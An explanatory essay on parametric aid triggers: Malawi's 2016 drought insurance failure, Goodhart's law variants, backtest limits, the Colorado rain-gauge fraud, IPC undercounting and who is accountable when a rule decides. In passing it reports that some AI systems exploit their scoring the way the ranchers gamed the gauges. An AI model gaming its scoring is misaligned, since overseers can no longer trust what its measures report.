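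Reeves agrees that the maize was the main reason the policy didn't pay at first, but he lists many other faults. The model didn't account for the heat, which dries crops out faster, or give extra weight to a dry spell during flowering. It left out food prices, although in May maize cost over 60 per cent more than its three-year average for that time of year. It also compared each district with the median of its own last five seasons, most of them drier than the long-run average, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry. In a closed presentation that Reeves quotes, ARC called the outcome a "perfect storm", in which errors that usually cancel out had all pushed the same way.

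e-Pact's evaluators looked at the university's findings, which ARC hadn't published. These confirmed that farmers had taken up fast-ripening maize. The government had encouraged them, because it expected a drought and wanted crops that would mature quickly. But the researchers also found low yields in both fast and slow varieties. This is awkward for ARC's explanation, because if the slow maize failed too, an accurate model of slow maize should also have shown a disaster. The evaluators judged the crop assumption a significant factor, but couldn't confirm that it explained the whole failure.

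The corrected estimate is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because ARC already knew the outcome when it made the correction. Reeves reports that an earlier ARC analysis had tried switching to fast-ripening maize, which raised the estimated number of people affected, but not enough to trigger a payout.

African Risk Capacity called the new result a "reasonable representation of the situation on the ground". The model's figure of two million was less than a third of the committee's 6.7 million, but the two figures measure different things. The model was meant to isolate the effect of one season's poor rain, while the committee counted everyone who would go short of food for any reason. The previous harvest had already left 2.8 million people needing help. Even a perfect drought model would probably have given a number below 6.7 million, though nobody has established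 how far below. This is a better defense of the model than of the policy, because people already impoverished by an earlier drought or flood need help most, and the policy wasn't designed to count that earlier damage.

### What changed afterwards

Malawi didn't renew its policy for the next season. According to e-Pact, by 2017 ARC was looking into adding temperature and the timing of dry spells to the model, and hoped to have outside experts review how each country set up the model. ARC was already comparing the model's results with conditions on the ground, but not before deciding whether to pay.

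Five years later, *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Hillier, Ward and colleagues, 2022) found that worries about basis risk remained and that governments were losing confidence in the drought model, despite ARC's efforts to improve it. The number of countries in the insurance pool still grew from three in 2018–19 to 13 in 2021–22. The evaluators attribute this largely to donors' premium subsidies and to a scheme that lets aid agencies buy matching cover, so the growth isn't good evidence that governments trusted the index more.

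Malawi eventually came back, and its policies have paid out in at least three later droughts. In 2022, ARC paid $14.2 million after the country's driest season since 1981 (Insurance Insider ILS, *African Risk Capacity to pay out $14.2mn in Malawi drought cover*). Households received 50 kg of maize or 25,000 kwacha a month for one to three months (African Risk Capacity, *Process Evaluation to Help Countries Improve Their Operational Plan and Implementation*, 2024). In 2024, the government declared a disaster in March, and the dry spells reached the policy's threshold in April (Africa Science News, *UNHCR provides critical assistance to Malawi nationals and refugees amid crippling drought*). The $11.2 million payout arrived in August, in time to support food aid for around 235,000 households (ABC News, *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million*).

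An index can detect a drought and still bring people very little, because the payout also depends on how much cover the premium bought. Malawi had two drought insurance policies for 2024/25. The traditional one paid about $3.07 million, and a new anticipatory one, which responds to poor rain early in the season, paid $311,037, according to Artemis' *ARC pays out $3.3m as Malawi's parametric drought insurance triggers*. ARC's model had estimated that the drought could affect up to 9 million people, according to the Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme's *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance*. For 9 million people, the two payouts together come to about 38 cents per person.

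These payouts show that the model can detect a drought in Malawi, but not how often it would miss one or whether the largest payouts go to the worst years.

*Technical Analysis to Inform the Trigger Design for Adaptive Safety Nets* (Choularton, Mookerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes two triggers for the Malawian government's cash-transfer programme. The main one uses satellite data, and the second uses conditions on the ground in case the satellites miss something. In one option, the main trigger would fire if rainfall over 30 days early in the season fell below 50 to 60 per cent of normal. If it didn't fire, the programme could still expand in March if the district was in IPC Phase 3, the "crisis" level, which an area reaches when at least 20 per cent of its people are in crisis or worse. A second trigger reduces missed crises, but it also adds any false alarms of its own.

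### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Nobody in Malawi had to cheat for the index to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, provide a way to separate failures of this kind from those that involve people's responses. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once decisions depend on it. They describe four variants:

- Regressional: anyone who selects cases by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors.
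- Extremal: at extreme values, the measure may relate to the goal differently than it does in ordinary cases.
- Causal: the decision-maker's own action changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the measure, for instance by tampering with it.

The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law don't require anyone to act on the world, as the causal and adversarial variants do. They require only selection, and a trigger selects whenever it separates the seasons that receive money from those that don't. It's debatable whether these two variants should count as Goodhart's law, since the index was just as unreliable before anyone used it, though its errors start to matter once money depends on it.

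### When the index exaggerates

Suppose X is a drought index and Y is people's need, both measured in standard deviations above their averages, so that higher is worse. Suppose they are jointly normal with correlation ρ = 0.7. For any reading x, need then follows a normal distribution with

mean ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²)

If the index is exactly 2, expected need is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, with a standard deviation of √0.51, or about 0.71. A need of 2 is 0.6 above that expected value, or 0.84 standard deviations, so the chance that need is 2 or more is about 20 per cent.

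An extreme reading usually has two causes, a bad season and an error in the same direction, and only the bad season hurts anyone. A reading 2 standard deviations above average is still informative, because the chance that need is below average is then only about 2.5 per cent. But the expected need is about 1.4 standard deviations above average. Need reaches that level about once in 12 seasons, while the index reaches 2 about once in 44, so a fund that takes the index at face value will expect a much rarer disaster than it usually finds.

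A trigger set at 2 would also fire on readings above 2, which are stronger evidence, but need would still be 2 or more in only about 32 per cent of the seasons when it fired. Because the example is symmetrical, the trigger would also fire in only about 32 per cent of the seasons when need is that great.

The same correlation is much less useful for identifying the rarest disasters than for identifying more common events. If the trigger fires in the worst fifth of seasons by the index, and "severe" means the worst fifth by need, it catches about 56 per cent of severe seasons. In 100 seasons it would miss roughly 9 crises and raise roughly 9 false alarms, slightly worse than the original threshold in the invented drought district.

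*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, says this variant seems the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Here that means planning for a need of 1.4 when the index reads 2. But Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid the regressional effect with an inexact measure. Both can be right, because discounting the reading corrects the average error but doesn't identify which districts were badly hit. A better index helps, but even with a correlation of 0.9 between index and need, a reading of 2 implies only about a one-in-three chance that need is 2 or more.

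These figures assume a normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal.

Suppose a satellite fault produces a reading of 4 once in 500 seasons, whatever the weather. Real conditions produce a reading of 4 or more only about once in 30,000 seasons. A reading of 4 is therefore almost certainly due to a fault, and the fund should expect roughly average need. A reading of 2 would then be better evidence of a drought than a reading of 4.

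### Why the rare years are different

In the extremal variant, the relationship between index and need is different in the years that matter most. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. One is that the designers' formula was too simple, but nobody could tell from ordinary years. Suppose the harvest loss, in per cent, is really s/2 + s²/50, where s is the rainfall shortfall in per cent. A designer who has seen only shortfalls of 5, 10 and 15 per cent fits a straight line to the data.

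| Rainfall shortfall | Actual harvest loss | Loss predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 7% | 7.3% |
| 15% | 12% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 75% | 43.3% |

Suppose an index uses a line to predict harvest losses from rainfall, and its predictions are within about a third of a percentage point of the actual losses in every year the designer has seen. Then a drought halves the rainfall and farmers lose three-quarters of their harvest. The line predicts a loss of less than 50 per cent, so a trigger set to pay at 50 per cent doesn't pay.

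The other way an index can fail is through a change of regime, where a formula that was correct in ordinary conditions no longer applies. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. A storm trigger that relied on such gauges could fail in the storms that do the most damage.

Malawi's food market probably changed in a similar way. In an ordinary year, a family with a poor harvest can buy maize. In 2016 the government's grain reserve was nearly empty, neighbouring countries were also short of grain and reluctant to export it, and prices had jumped. The same loss of rain could then cause much more hunger, and a formula fitted on years when families could buy food would underestimate that hunger.

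*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values within the range of the data, and extrapolation, which estimates values beyond it. Designers can estimate the regressional error from the data they have, but they may get no warning of the extremal error.

Manheim and Garrabrant worry about AI because it can optimise a measure so much more strongly. Extreme values reach a drought trigger only when the weather produces them, whereas a system that maximises a measure will push towards them. The trigger is therefore a fair analogy for what goes wrong at extreme values, but a poor guide to how often an AI system would reach them.

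### What a backtest can and cannot reveal

Designers can look for these faults with a backtest, which gives a reasonable idea of how often a trigger will fire. It can also expose gross errors, such as a national average that stays normal through repeated regional droughts. It reveals much less about missed crises, because the record contains so few severe events.

Suppose severe droughts come once in five years and a trigger has caught every one in the record. The table shows the highest true miss rate that would still give at least a 5 per cent chance of that perfect result. For n droughts, this rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

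| Length of record | Severe droughts | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 | 78% |
| 20 years | 4 | 53% |
| 40 years | 8 | 31% |
| 100 years | 20 | 14% |

A disaster that happens about once every 20 years would appear only about twice in a 40-year record, so the first row would apply to it.

Trying many triggers makes a perfect result even less impressive. Choularton and colleagues built eight indexes from each of six satellite data sets, 48 in all. Suppose each index caught only half of severe droughts, and their errors were independent. Over four droughts, each would have a one-in-16 chance of a perfect score, so about three would get one by luck. The real indexes overlap a good deal. The team also compared them with crop yields, later food insecurity and each other, which gives some protection against lucky results. But those comparisons have their own errors,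 and the food-insecurity forecasts, for instance, didn't always match later assessments of actual conditions.

A backtest also assumes that the past resembles the present. In an interim analysis that Reeves cites, ARC suggested that it may have made the mistake over maize because it had focused on matching the model to historic droughts. A model of slow-ripening maize could match those droughts well if farmers were growing that kind at the time. Errors that usually cancel out can also go unnoticed until a year when they don't.

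Even two seasons can raise doubts about an index. ARC calculated that Malawi would have received $15.6 million for 2014/15 if it had held a policy then. That harvest left 2.8 million people needing food aid. The next one left 6.7 million in need, and ARC first offered nothing, then $8.1 million. Floods and the lingering effects of earlier disasters explain some of the difference, but on these figures the larger payout would have gone to the year with less hunger.

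Designers can learn more from past weather if they test it under different assumptions. Changing the assumed type of maize raised the estimate for 2015/16 nearly a hundredfold. If ARC and the government had run earlier seasons with both types before signing the policy, they might have seen how much the estimate depended on what farmers planted. They might also have found nothing, because ARC says the rainfall pattern that year was particularly bad for the faster-maturing maize, and the earlier seasons may not have included one like it.

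## What happens when people respond to the index?

An index can also become less reliable because people know that money depends on it. Parametric designs are supposed to help with one version of this problem. An insurer that pays for reported losses faces moral hazard, meaning that people who expect compensation take more risks or do less to protect themselves. A farmer whose policy covers a failed harvest has less reason to save a struggling crop and some reason to exaggerate the damage. If the policy pays on rainfall instead, which she can't control, she gets the same sum whether the crop lives or dies, so she still gains by saving it.

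The last point is weaker than it looks. An insurer pays based on a measurement of the weather, and someone may be able to manipulate that measurement even though nobody can change the weather at will.

### Rain gauges on the High Plains

The clearest documented case comes from US crop insurance rather than aid. A federal programme for pasture and forage bases its payouts on rainfall alone. According to The Colorado Sun, the government divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four reliable weather stations. A farmer picks two months that matter for her grass and a rainfall threshold, such as 80 per cent of the square's long-run average. If rainfall is below the threshold, the policy pays even if the grass grew well. The government covers about half the premium, and the farmer doesn't owe the rest until the end of the season.

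Between July 2016 and June 2017, two ranchers from Springfield, Colorado, and several helpers made rain gauges record less rain than had fallen. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, reports that they covered some gauges, blocked or tipped others, and cut wires. The Colorado Sun reports that the conspirators had collected about $3 million by the end of June 2017. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and some AI systems exploit their scoring in much the same way.

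The feature that protects an index from moral hazard made this fraud more profitable. Someone who fakes a crop failure under an ordinary policy has to hide the crop or give it up, but the ranchers could keep a good season's grass and still collect a drought payment. Other farmers with policies in the same squares may have been paid too, without knowing the drought was false.

Weather Service staff noticed storms passing over stations that recorded no rain, and technicians filed more than a dozen repair tickets for damaged or obstructed gauges. Even then, the local director and her staff suspected faulty equipment. She had seen no other case of tampering in 31 years. In early 2017, Department of Agriculture investigators who had seen warning signs in the insurance claims contacted the Weather Service, and the two agencies compared what they knew. The insurance records showed a motive that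 was missing from the weather records, but couldn't establish on their own that rain had fallen.

Prosecutors did not indict the ranchers until 2023. Both pleaded guilty. The court sentenced one to two months in prison and the other to six, and ordered $3.1 million in restitution. The ranchers also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle the civil claims, without admitting anything beyond their pleas. A farmhand who had taken part and later became a whistleblower claimed that the fraud went back to at least 2010. Prosecutors looked into the earlier years but ran into statutes of limitations.

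These penalties deter people only if they expect to get caught. Leaving prison aside, a scheme that brings in $3 million and costs $6.6 million if it fails is worth trying unless the chance of getting caught is above about 45 per cent.

Something similar may have happened to a humanitarian trigger. Madhav and colleagues warn that people could game triggers, but they name no example, and neither do the prosecutors or The Colorado Sun. The lack of examples is weak evidence that aid triggers are safe from tampering. Colorado had several gauges in each square, technicians who visited them, insurance investigators, and a law that rewards whistleblowers (the farmhand's estate is due about $500,000). In a district with one gauge and no visiting technician, readings from a blocked gauge would look like a drought.

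Aid recipients have less to gain from manipulating an index, though. The ranchers owned policies that paid them directly, while CERF's money goes to aid agencies, and a family that eventually gets some of it can't claim a particular sum. Many triggers also rely on satellites or on forecasts made in another country. Triggers that depend on local people's counts and judgements are the most exposed to manipulation.

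### A surplus just below the line

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) depends heavily on judgement. In each country, analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities study household surveys, food prices and other evidence. They then agree in private on the share of people in each area who are in crisis or worse. If that share reaches 20 per cent, the area moves from Phase 2 to Phase 3, which signals an urgent need for help. Donors and agencies use the results to guide about $6 billion of aid a year. A working group that wanted money for its country would therefore have a reason to put doubtful areas at 20 per cent or slightly above.

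Many donors suspect that this happens. Michelson and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, tested the suspicion on 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. They used a bunching test, which economists have applied to taxes. If a tax rate jumps at a certain income and unusually many people report earning slightly less than that, some of them have probably adjusted their income or their report.

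Applied to hunger, the test assumes that the true figures for thousands of areas are spread smoothly, with no natural pile-up on either side of the 20 per cent threshold. The researchers counted the assessments at each 5 per cent step and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the steps near the threshold. They used the curve to estimate what the omitted counts would have been without the threshold. If the curve predicts 90 areas at 15 per cent and 80 at 20 per cent, but the real counts are 120 and 50, about 30 areas appear to have moved down a step.

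The real data had 46 per cent more assessments at 15 per cent than the curve predicted, but 15 per cent fewer at 25 per cent and 19 per cent fewer at 30 per cent. (The count at 20 per cent was 3 per cent low, which could be chance.) The missing assessments above the line roughly matched the surplus below it. So the working groups do seem to treat the threshold as special, but they seem to favour figures below it, while donors suspect the opposite.

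There are 46 per cent more areas at 15 per cent than the curve predicts. If it predicts 100 and there are 146, the surplus is 46 out of 146, or about a third of the areas at that level. Michelson and colleagues write in their manuscript that 46 per cent of the places in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or above. That doesn't follow, because the surplus is a smaller share than 46 per cent and applies only to areas at 15 per cent, not to those at 5 or 10.

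Their best-known result comes from a different method. For 1,849 of the assessments, covering 15 countries between 2020 and 2022, they had the survey indicators that the working groups had used, such as how varied people's diets are and whether they skip meals. A simple average of the indicators put 293.1 million people in crisis or worse, against 226.9 million in the official assessments. On that basis, the groups missed 66.2 million people, or more than one in five. Some people appear in several rounds of assessment, so neither total is the number of people hungry worldwide at one time.

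Michelson and colleagues estimate that bunching around the threshold explains only about 4.3 million of that 66.2 million gap, or 6.5 per cent. The groups also chose low figures in areas far from 20 per cent, where a slightly different number wouldn't have changed the phase. This suggests a general habit of caution more than a deliberate effort to keep particular areas out of Phase 3.

### Caution or manipulation?

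The researchers, too, attribute the undercounting to caution. Kathy Baylis, one of the team, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that the committees worry about being accused of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount". The data somewhat support this. The committees undercounted more when their indicators disagreed, and not at all for Phase 4 and above, where the guidance is more straightforward. In 21 interviews with people who knew the system, nobody complained that it was too cautious about Phases 3 and 4, while many thought it inflated the numbers.

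If this is right, donors' distrust has made the measure less accurate. An analyst with two defensible figures picks the lower one because of how donors might react to the higher one, and hungry people may lose aid as a result. This can happen even if the analyst is honest and has nothing to gain.

The bunching test can't show what anyone intended, and the larger estimate depends on a benchmark that may be wrong, because nobody can observe the true number of hungry people. The IPC trains its analysts not to simply average the indicators, because the same behaviour can mean different things in different places. Eating wild food, for example, is normal for well-fed households in some regions and a sign of distress in others. Michelson and colleagues found that dropping each indicator in turn made no real difference to their result, but that doesn't rule out good local reasons for departing from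 the average.

The groups may also have allowed for food aid they expected to arrive. Only Afghanistan had enough data to check this, and the evidence there was weak. The groups may also have been inconsistent. *Inside the black box*, a paper on the same assessments, reports some evidence that working groups weigh indicators differently over time for the same location.

The IPC doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the 2025 paper. It had approached the researchers in 2021 to ask for an evaluation, and the paper presents the main findings, according to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*. Baylis's research group, the EDGE Lab (2024), had already reported that this evaluation, the first outside study of the system's accuracy, concluded that the groups classify too few people as in crisis.

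This matters for triggers that use the classification as a safeguard. In the design for Malawi's cash-transfer programme, a district's Phase 3 status was the backup in case the satellites missed a drought. If analysts settle on 15 per cent when the evidence conflicts, some districts that need the backup would not get it. The evidence would conflict when satellites miss a drought that household surveys detect, which is when the backup is needed.

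### Disease triggers

When a payout depends on disease case counts, the government that would receive it often reports those counts. Madhav and colleagues describe how a government might relax its control measures until the count reaches the threshold, with the temptation growing as the count gets closer. They find a half-hearted response more plausible. Strict measures damage the economy, and a payout becomes more likely if weak ones fail. In either case, the reported count could be accurate, but more people would have caught the disease.

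Officials may similarly become more or less willing to declare an emergency if doing so releases money. Outsiders also have more reason to doubt officials whose own agency receives some of that money.

A payout can also encourage governments to look harder for cases. Suppose a disease infects 1,000 people a year and clinics detect 20 per cent of them, so the government reports 200 cases. An insurer agrees to pay at 300. If the clinics start detecting 40 per cent, the government reports 400 cases and the insurer has to pay, though no more people are ill. The extra patients detected are better off because doctors can treat them. But the insurer set its price using the old detection rate, so it now pays out in ordinary years. This is a causal Goodhart effect, because the promise of money changes how reported cases relate to actual disease.

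Madhav and colleagues consider better surveillance the more plausible response and a welcome one. They expect it mainly for diseases such as Lassa fever, which circulates constantly in parts of West Africa where many cases go unrecorded. Malaysia has less to gain from searching for Nipah virus, which rarely appears there. Even for Lassa fever, they doubt the effect would often be large, because good surveillance usually costs more than these policies pay. Countries can also suffer for reporting an outbreak, as South Africa did after it became the first to report the Omicron variant of COVID-19. A government that fears such consequences has a reason to underreport, however much the trigger would pay.

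### When successful aid looks like a false alarm

Aid can change the relationship between an index and hunger. Hope Michelson says of the IPC's assessments that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong", because donors who believe a warning may prevent the crisis it predicted.

Suppose a trigger fires in 20 seasons that would all have brought severe hunger without aid, and early aid prevents the hunger in 12 of them. An evaluator who looks only at what happened will count those 12 as false alarms. If the fund then sets a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, it will withhold aid in some seasons when aid would have prevented severe hunger.

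To avoid this, the evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the aid. She could look at similar districts that received none, or check whether the drought occurred as forecast. The second method is easier, but it assumes that the drought would have caused hunger, which basis risk puts in doubt.

### What the defences cost

Designers can make an index harder to game, though each way of doing so has a price.

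| Defence | Cost in speed | Cost in simplicity or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent sources | Delay if all of them must agree | More data to maintain, and a rule for disagreements |
| Sensors outside the beneficiary's reach | Usually none | Measurements further from people's actual losses |
| Graded payouts | Little | A longer formula, and some reward for cheating at more readings |
| Audits of anomalies | None if the audit follows payment, but possibly weeks if it comes first | Inspectors, records, and some way to penalise fraud |

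The benefit of extra sources depends on how the designers combine them. Suppose an index is the average of four rain gauges, rainfall is normal, and somebody blocks one gauge completely. The average falls to 75 per cent of normal, which triggers a policy with an 80 per cent threshold. If the index used the median instead, the reading would stay at 100 per cent, and a cheat would have to block at least two gauges.

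Combining whole triggers involves a similar choice. Suppose two sources each detect 80 per cent of droughts, and their errors are independent. If either source can release the money, the trigger catches 96 per cent of droughts, but a cheat has to corrupt only one source. Requiring both sources would force him to corrupt both, but the trigger would then catch only 64 per cent. Nigeria's flood trigger fires on either of two forecasts, which is probably the right choice for a river forecast computed far away, because local people would find it very hard to alter.

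Sources that appear independent may not be. Madhav and colleagues point out that international agencies can check the quality of case counts but generally get them from governments. Independent data can also disappear. The World Food Programme conducted 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, 30 per cent fewer than before, according to Down To Earth's *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver*. That year, 18 countries and territories couldn't produce hunger data good enough for the main annual report on food crises.

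Putting the sensor out of people's reach, such as on a satellite, is the strongest protection against tampering, but it increases basis risk. In 2016, officials in Malawi could see ruined crops that a satellite-based model had missed. The people closest to a disaster usually know the most about it and also have the most to gain from a payout, so designers who exclude their reports to prevent fraud also lose information. Testing sewage for viruses, which Madhav and colleagues mention as a possible basis for new triggers, might avoid some of this trade-off because it doesn't depend on clinics finding and reporting patients. But to do more than detect a virus, designers would need years of readings to know what is normal.

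Graded payouts reduce the reward for a small lie near the threshold. Suppose a policy pays $5 million once a country reports 300 cases. A health ministry with 290 can gain the full $5 million by inventing 10 more. If the policy instead pays $10,000 for each case from the 51st to the 550th, the maximum is still $5 million, but 10 invented cases bring only $100,000. However, they bring that amount at almost any point in the outbreak, whereas under the first policy a ministry with 100 cases would gain nothing by inventing 10. Many real policies pay in a few large steps, so a small lie can bring in money near any of several thresholds, but less than the full payout each time.

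Audits work best against fraud that leaves traces in more than one set of records, as the fraud in Colorado did. Madhav and colleagues list several safeguards against unneeded payouts, such as restricting the money to agreed uses or requiring proof of loss before releasing it. They acknowledge that these conditions make a parametric policy more like the indemnity insurance it was meant to improve on. A humanitarian fund can stay fast by paying first and auditing later. But it can hardly take cash back from families who have spent it on food, so it can only penalize the officials or agencies that supplied false data.

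Requiring extra proof can also make a trigger harder to check. The World Bank's pandemic facility required evidence that an outbreak was still growing. Madhav and colleagues suspect this condition was partly meant to assure investors that the money would still be needed when it arrived. But outsiders couldn't easily get the data and documentation to reproduce the calculation, which gave them a reason to distrust the result.

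Michelson and colleagues propose an audit for the IPC in which a working group explains its reasoning whenever its figure is far from what the indicators suggest. This would take little time and leave the judgement with the analysts. It might also protect a group that wants to report a high number, because the group could point to its reasons if donors accused it of exaggerating.

A bunching test is less useful for checking individual decisions, because it can't identify which of the areas at 15 per cent belong above the line. It also needs a great many assessments. CERF, with 25 frameworks, has far too few readings to use it, so its staff would have to look into suspicious readings one at a time, as the investigators in Colorado did.

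## Who is answerable when a rule makes the decision?

When somebody blocks a rain gauge, investigators can look for the person who did it. It's harder to say who should answer when everyone follows the agreement and the money still doesn't come. An official who refuses a request for drought aid has made a decision that people can ask her to defend, but if a trigger fails to fire, the official on duty can truthfully say that she didn't decide anything.

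### Four kinds of accountability

Asking who is accountable can mean asking who caused the outcome, who owes an explanation for it, who deserves blame, or who owes a remedy. These can be different people. If a car hits a cyclist because a mechanic fitted its brakes badly, the driver helped cause the crash and should explain what happened, the mechanic deserves the blame, and an insurer may pay.

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) calls people responsible if they contributed to an outcome, and accountable if they have to answer for it or face sanctions. He wants accountability to match responsibility, because sanctions do little to change behaviour if they fall on people who couldn't have acted differently.

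A trigger moves all four kinds away from the official on the day.

| | An official decides each case | A trigger decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the outcome? | The official | Those who chose the index, supplied the data, set the threshold and signed, perhaps years earlier |
| Who owes an explanation? | The official or her superiors | Staff for the reading, designers for the threshold |
| Who deserves blame? | The official, if she ignored good evidence | Anyone who should have found the fault before signing, or who found it later and kept quiet |
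| Who owes a remedy? | The fund, which can reconsider the next day | Whoever the agreement names, which may be nobody |

Letting a rule make the decision weakens the explanation most. In the invented drought district, the original threshold missed 6 of 20 droughts. When it misses one, a staff member can explain that the index didn't reach the threshold. But she may not know why the designers thought six misses were acceptable, and they may have moved to other jobs.

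### Who knew what in Malawi

Malawi's drought insurance policy for 2015/16 shows how many parties can be involved in producing one number. They include a calculation agent, the party that determines whether the contract's condition has been met. African Risk Capacity (ARC) filled this role itself, using its own model.

| Role | Who had it | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
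|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Suppliers of satellite rainfall data | How accurate the rainfall figures were | Those figures, but nothing about crops |
| Modeller | ARC | How far the result depended on the type of maize | The model, and how thoroughly to test it |
| Government | Ministries and technical experts | Which seed they were urging farmers to plant | The crop assumption, before signing |
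| Funder | Malawi, which paid the premium, and Britain and Germany, which supplied ARC's capital | That index insurance for farmers had often missed real losses | The conditions of their money, such as a right to a review |
| Calculation agent | ARC | That officials were reporting ruined crops | Nothing in the formula, though it could raise the alarm |

ARC and the government had agreed that the model would assume slow-ripening maize. Reeves understands that the university researchers found that 60 per cent of the maize was a fast-ripening hybrid. ARC told him that nobody had the data to see this when the model was set up. He replies that the switch to hybrids shouldn't have surprised anyone, since the government and its donors had been promoting them.

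In its public statement, African Risk Capacity (ARC) describes the model as customised "for and by each country", in close consultation with the insurer. The board chair of its insurance company concluded that "national input data" need more careful checking. Both statements place most of the error on Malawi's side. The government knew more about seeds, but ARC was better placed to know how much the model's result depended on them, so it had a strong reason to ask. Each probably had only part of the information needed to spot the problem.

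The government also had less control than its signature suggests. Officials told Reeves that they could choose only among three sets of satellite data, although their experts wanted to use Malawi's own rain gauges. They had also asked for separate cover for different regions but hadn't got it. ARC says the parties raised this but never discussed it thoroughly. Government experts who worked with ARC had repeatedly asked for more training in how the model worked. The villagers in Reeves's discussion groups had never heard of ARC, so they couldn't have corrected its assumption about what they grew.

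### Too many hands

The problem of many hands, as Thompson calls it, is that so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. But he thinks people give up too easily on finding out. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he sets out the usual test for moral responsibility. A person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and she must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

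The error about the maize meets the causal part of the test, since correcting it produced a payout. But it caused the refusal to pay and contributed little to the hunger, because the eventual payout covered only about 2 per cent of the cost of the response. Thompson advises describing outcomes narrowly for this reason. Even if no one can be found responsible for 6.7 million people needing food, it may be possible to identify who should have checked the crop and so avoided an eight-month delay in paying $8.1 million.

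Thompson also addresses the familiar excuse that one person's vote made no difference. Suppose five officials vote on a threshold, three votes are enough, and all five vote for it. Each can say that it would have passed without her vote. If that excuses one of them, it excuses all five, and then nobody is responsible for the threshold. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Each of the five votes meets this test, because it would have been necessary if only two others had voted in favour.

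Ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence. Anyone who fits a model to old harvests should expect farming to have changed since then, so a designer can be answerable without having foreseen that maize would be the problem in Malawi. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked their options. Malawi could have declined the policy, and experts in the government told Reeves they had advised against buying it.

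Thompson concedes that the blame individuals deserve may still add up to much less than the harm. He proposes naming in advance the people who must monitor an organisation's design and change it or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone will know whom to blame, even if no one person was responsible for the original mistake.

A named reviewer would suit triggers well. CERF initially endorses a framework for two years, so the reviewer could report before each renewal on whether the assumptions still hold. But Thompson wants such overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable. These requirements conflict because the people who best understand a drought model tend to be the ones who built it or sell insurance based on it.

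### Does a rule leave a responsibility gap?

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find the person responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that with some machines no one is responsible. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

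A machine that keeps learning fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The operator didn't command this. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning method but couldn't predict what the lift would learn. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either responsible, because neither had enough control.

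His argument doesn't apply to a fixed trigger. He says the programmer is always responsible for errors in a conventional program, whose instructions people wrote line by line, because anyone can inspect and correct those instructions. A trigger's threshold is even easier to inspect. Complicated models may supply the number, but people chose to rely on them and could have tested them. In Malawi, responsibility seems to be missing only because it is divided among people who each did part of the work.

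Another of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, is closer to a trigger. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a wrong diagnosis if people clearly knew the machine's limits beforehand. By the same reasoning, the designers of a trigger should answer for the rate of missed crises they accepted, but perhaps not for a particular miss. That defence requires them to have disclosed the rate, which the people harmed by missed crises are often the last to learn.

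Philosophers also dispute whether machines that do learn create a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create one, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem.

### Blaming the nearest person

Organisations can also hold the wrong person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, and the technology keeps its reputation.

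One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in a tank, which was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the accident began.

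Elish expects this pattern mainly in the period just after a well-publicised accident, and where operators can see that something is wrong but lack the information or authority to fix it. It didn't happen with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients' reports of pain. Investigators also had months to trace the fault to the software before the story reached the press.

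Malawi partly fits her description. ARC called the model's technical engine "robust" and blamed the information people had put into it, much as the reactor's defenders praised the equipment. But the government wasn't helpless, because it had time to question the crop assumption before it signed, and its own staff advised farmers on seed.

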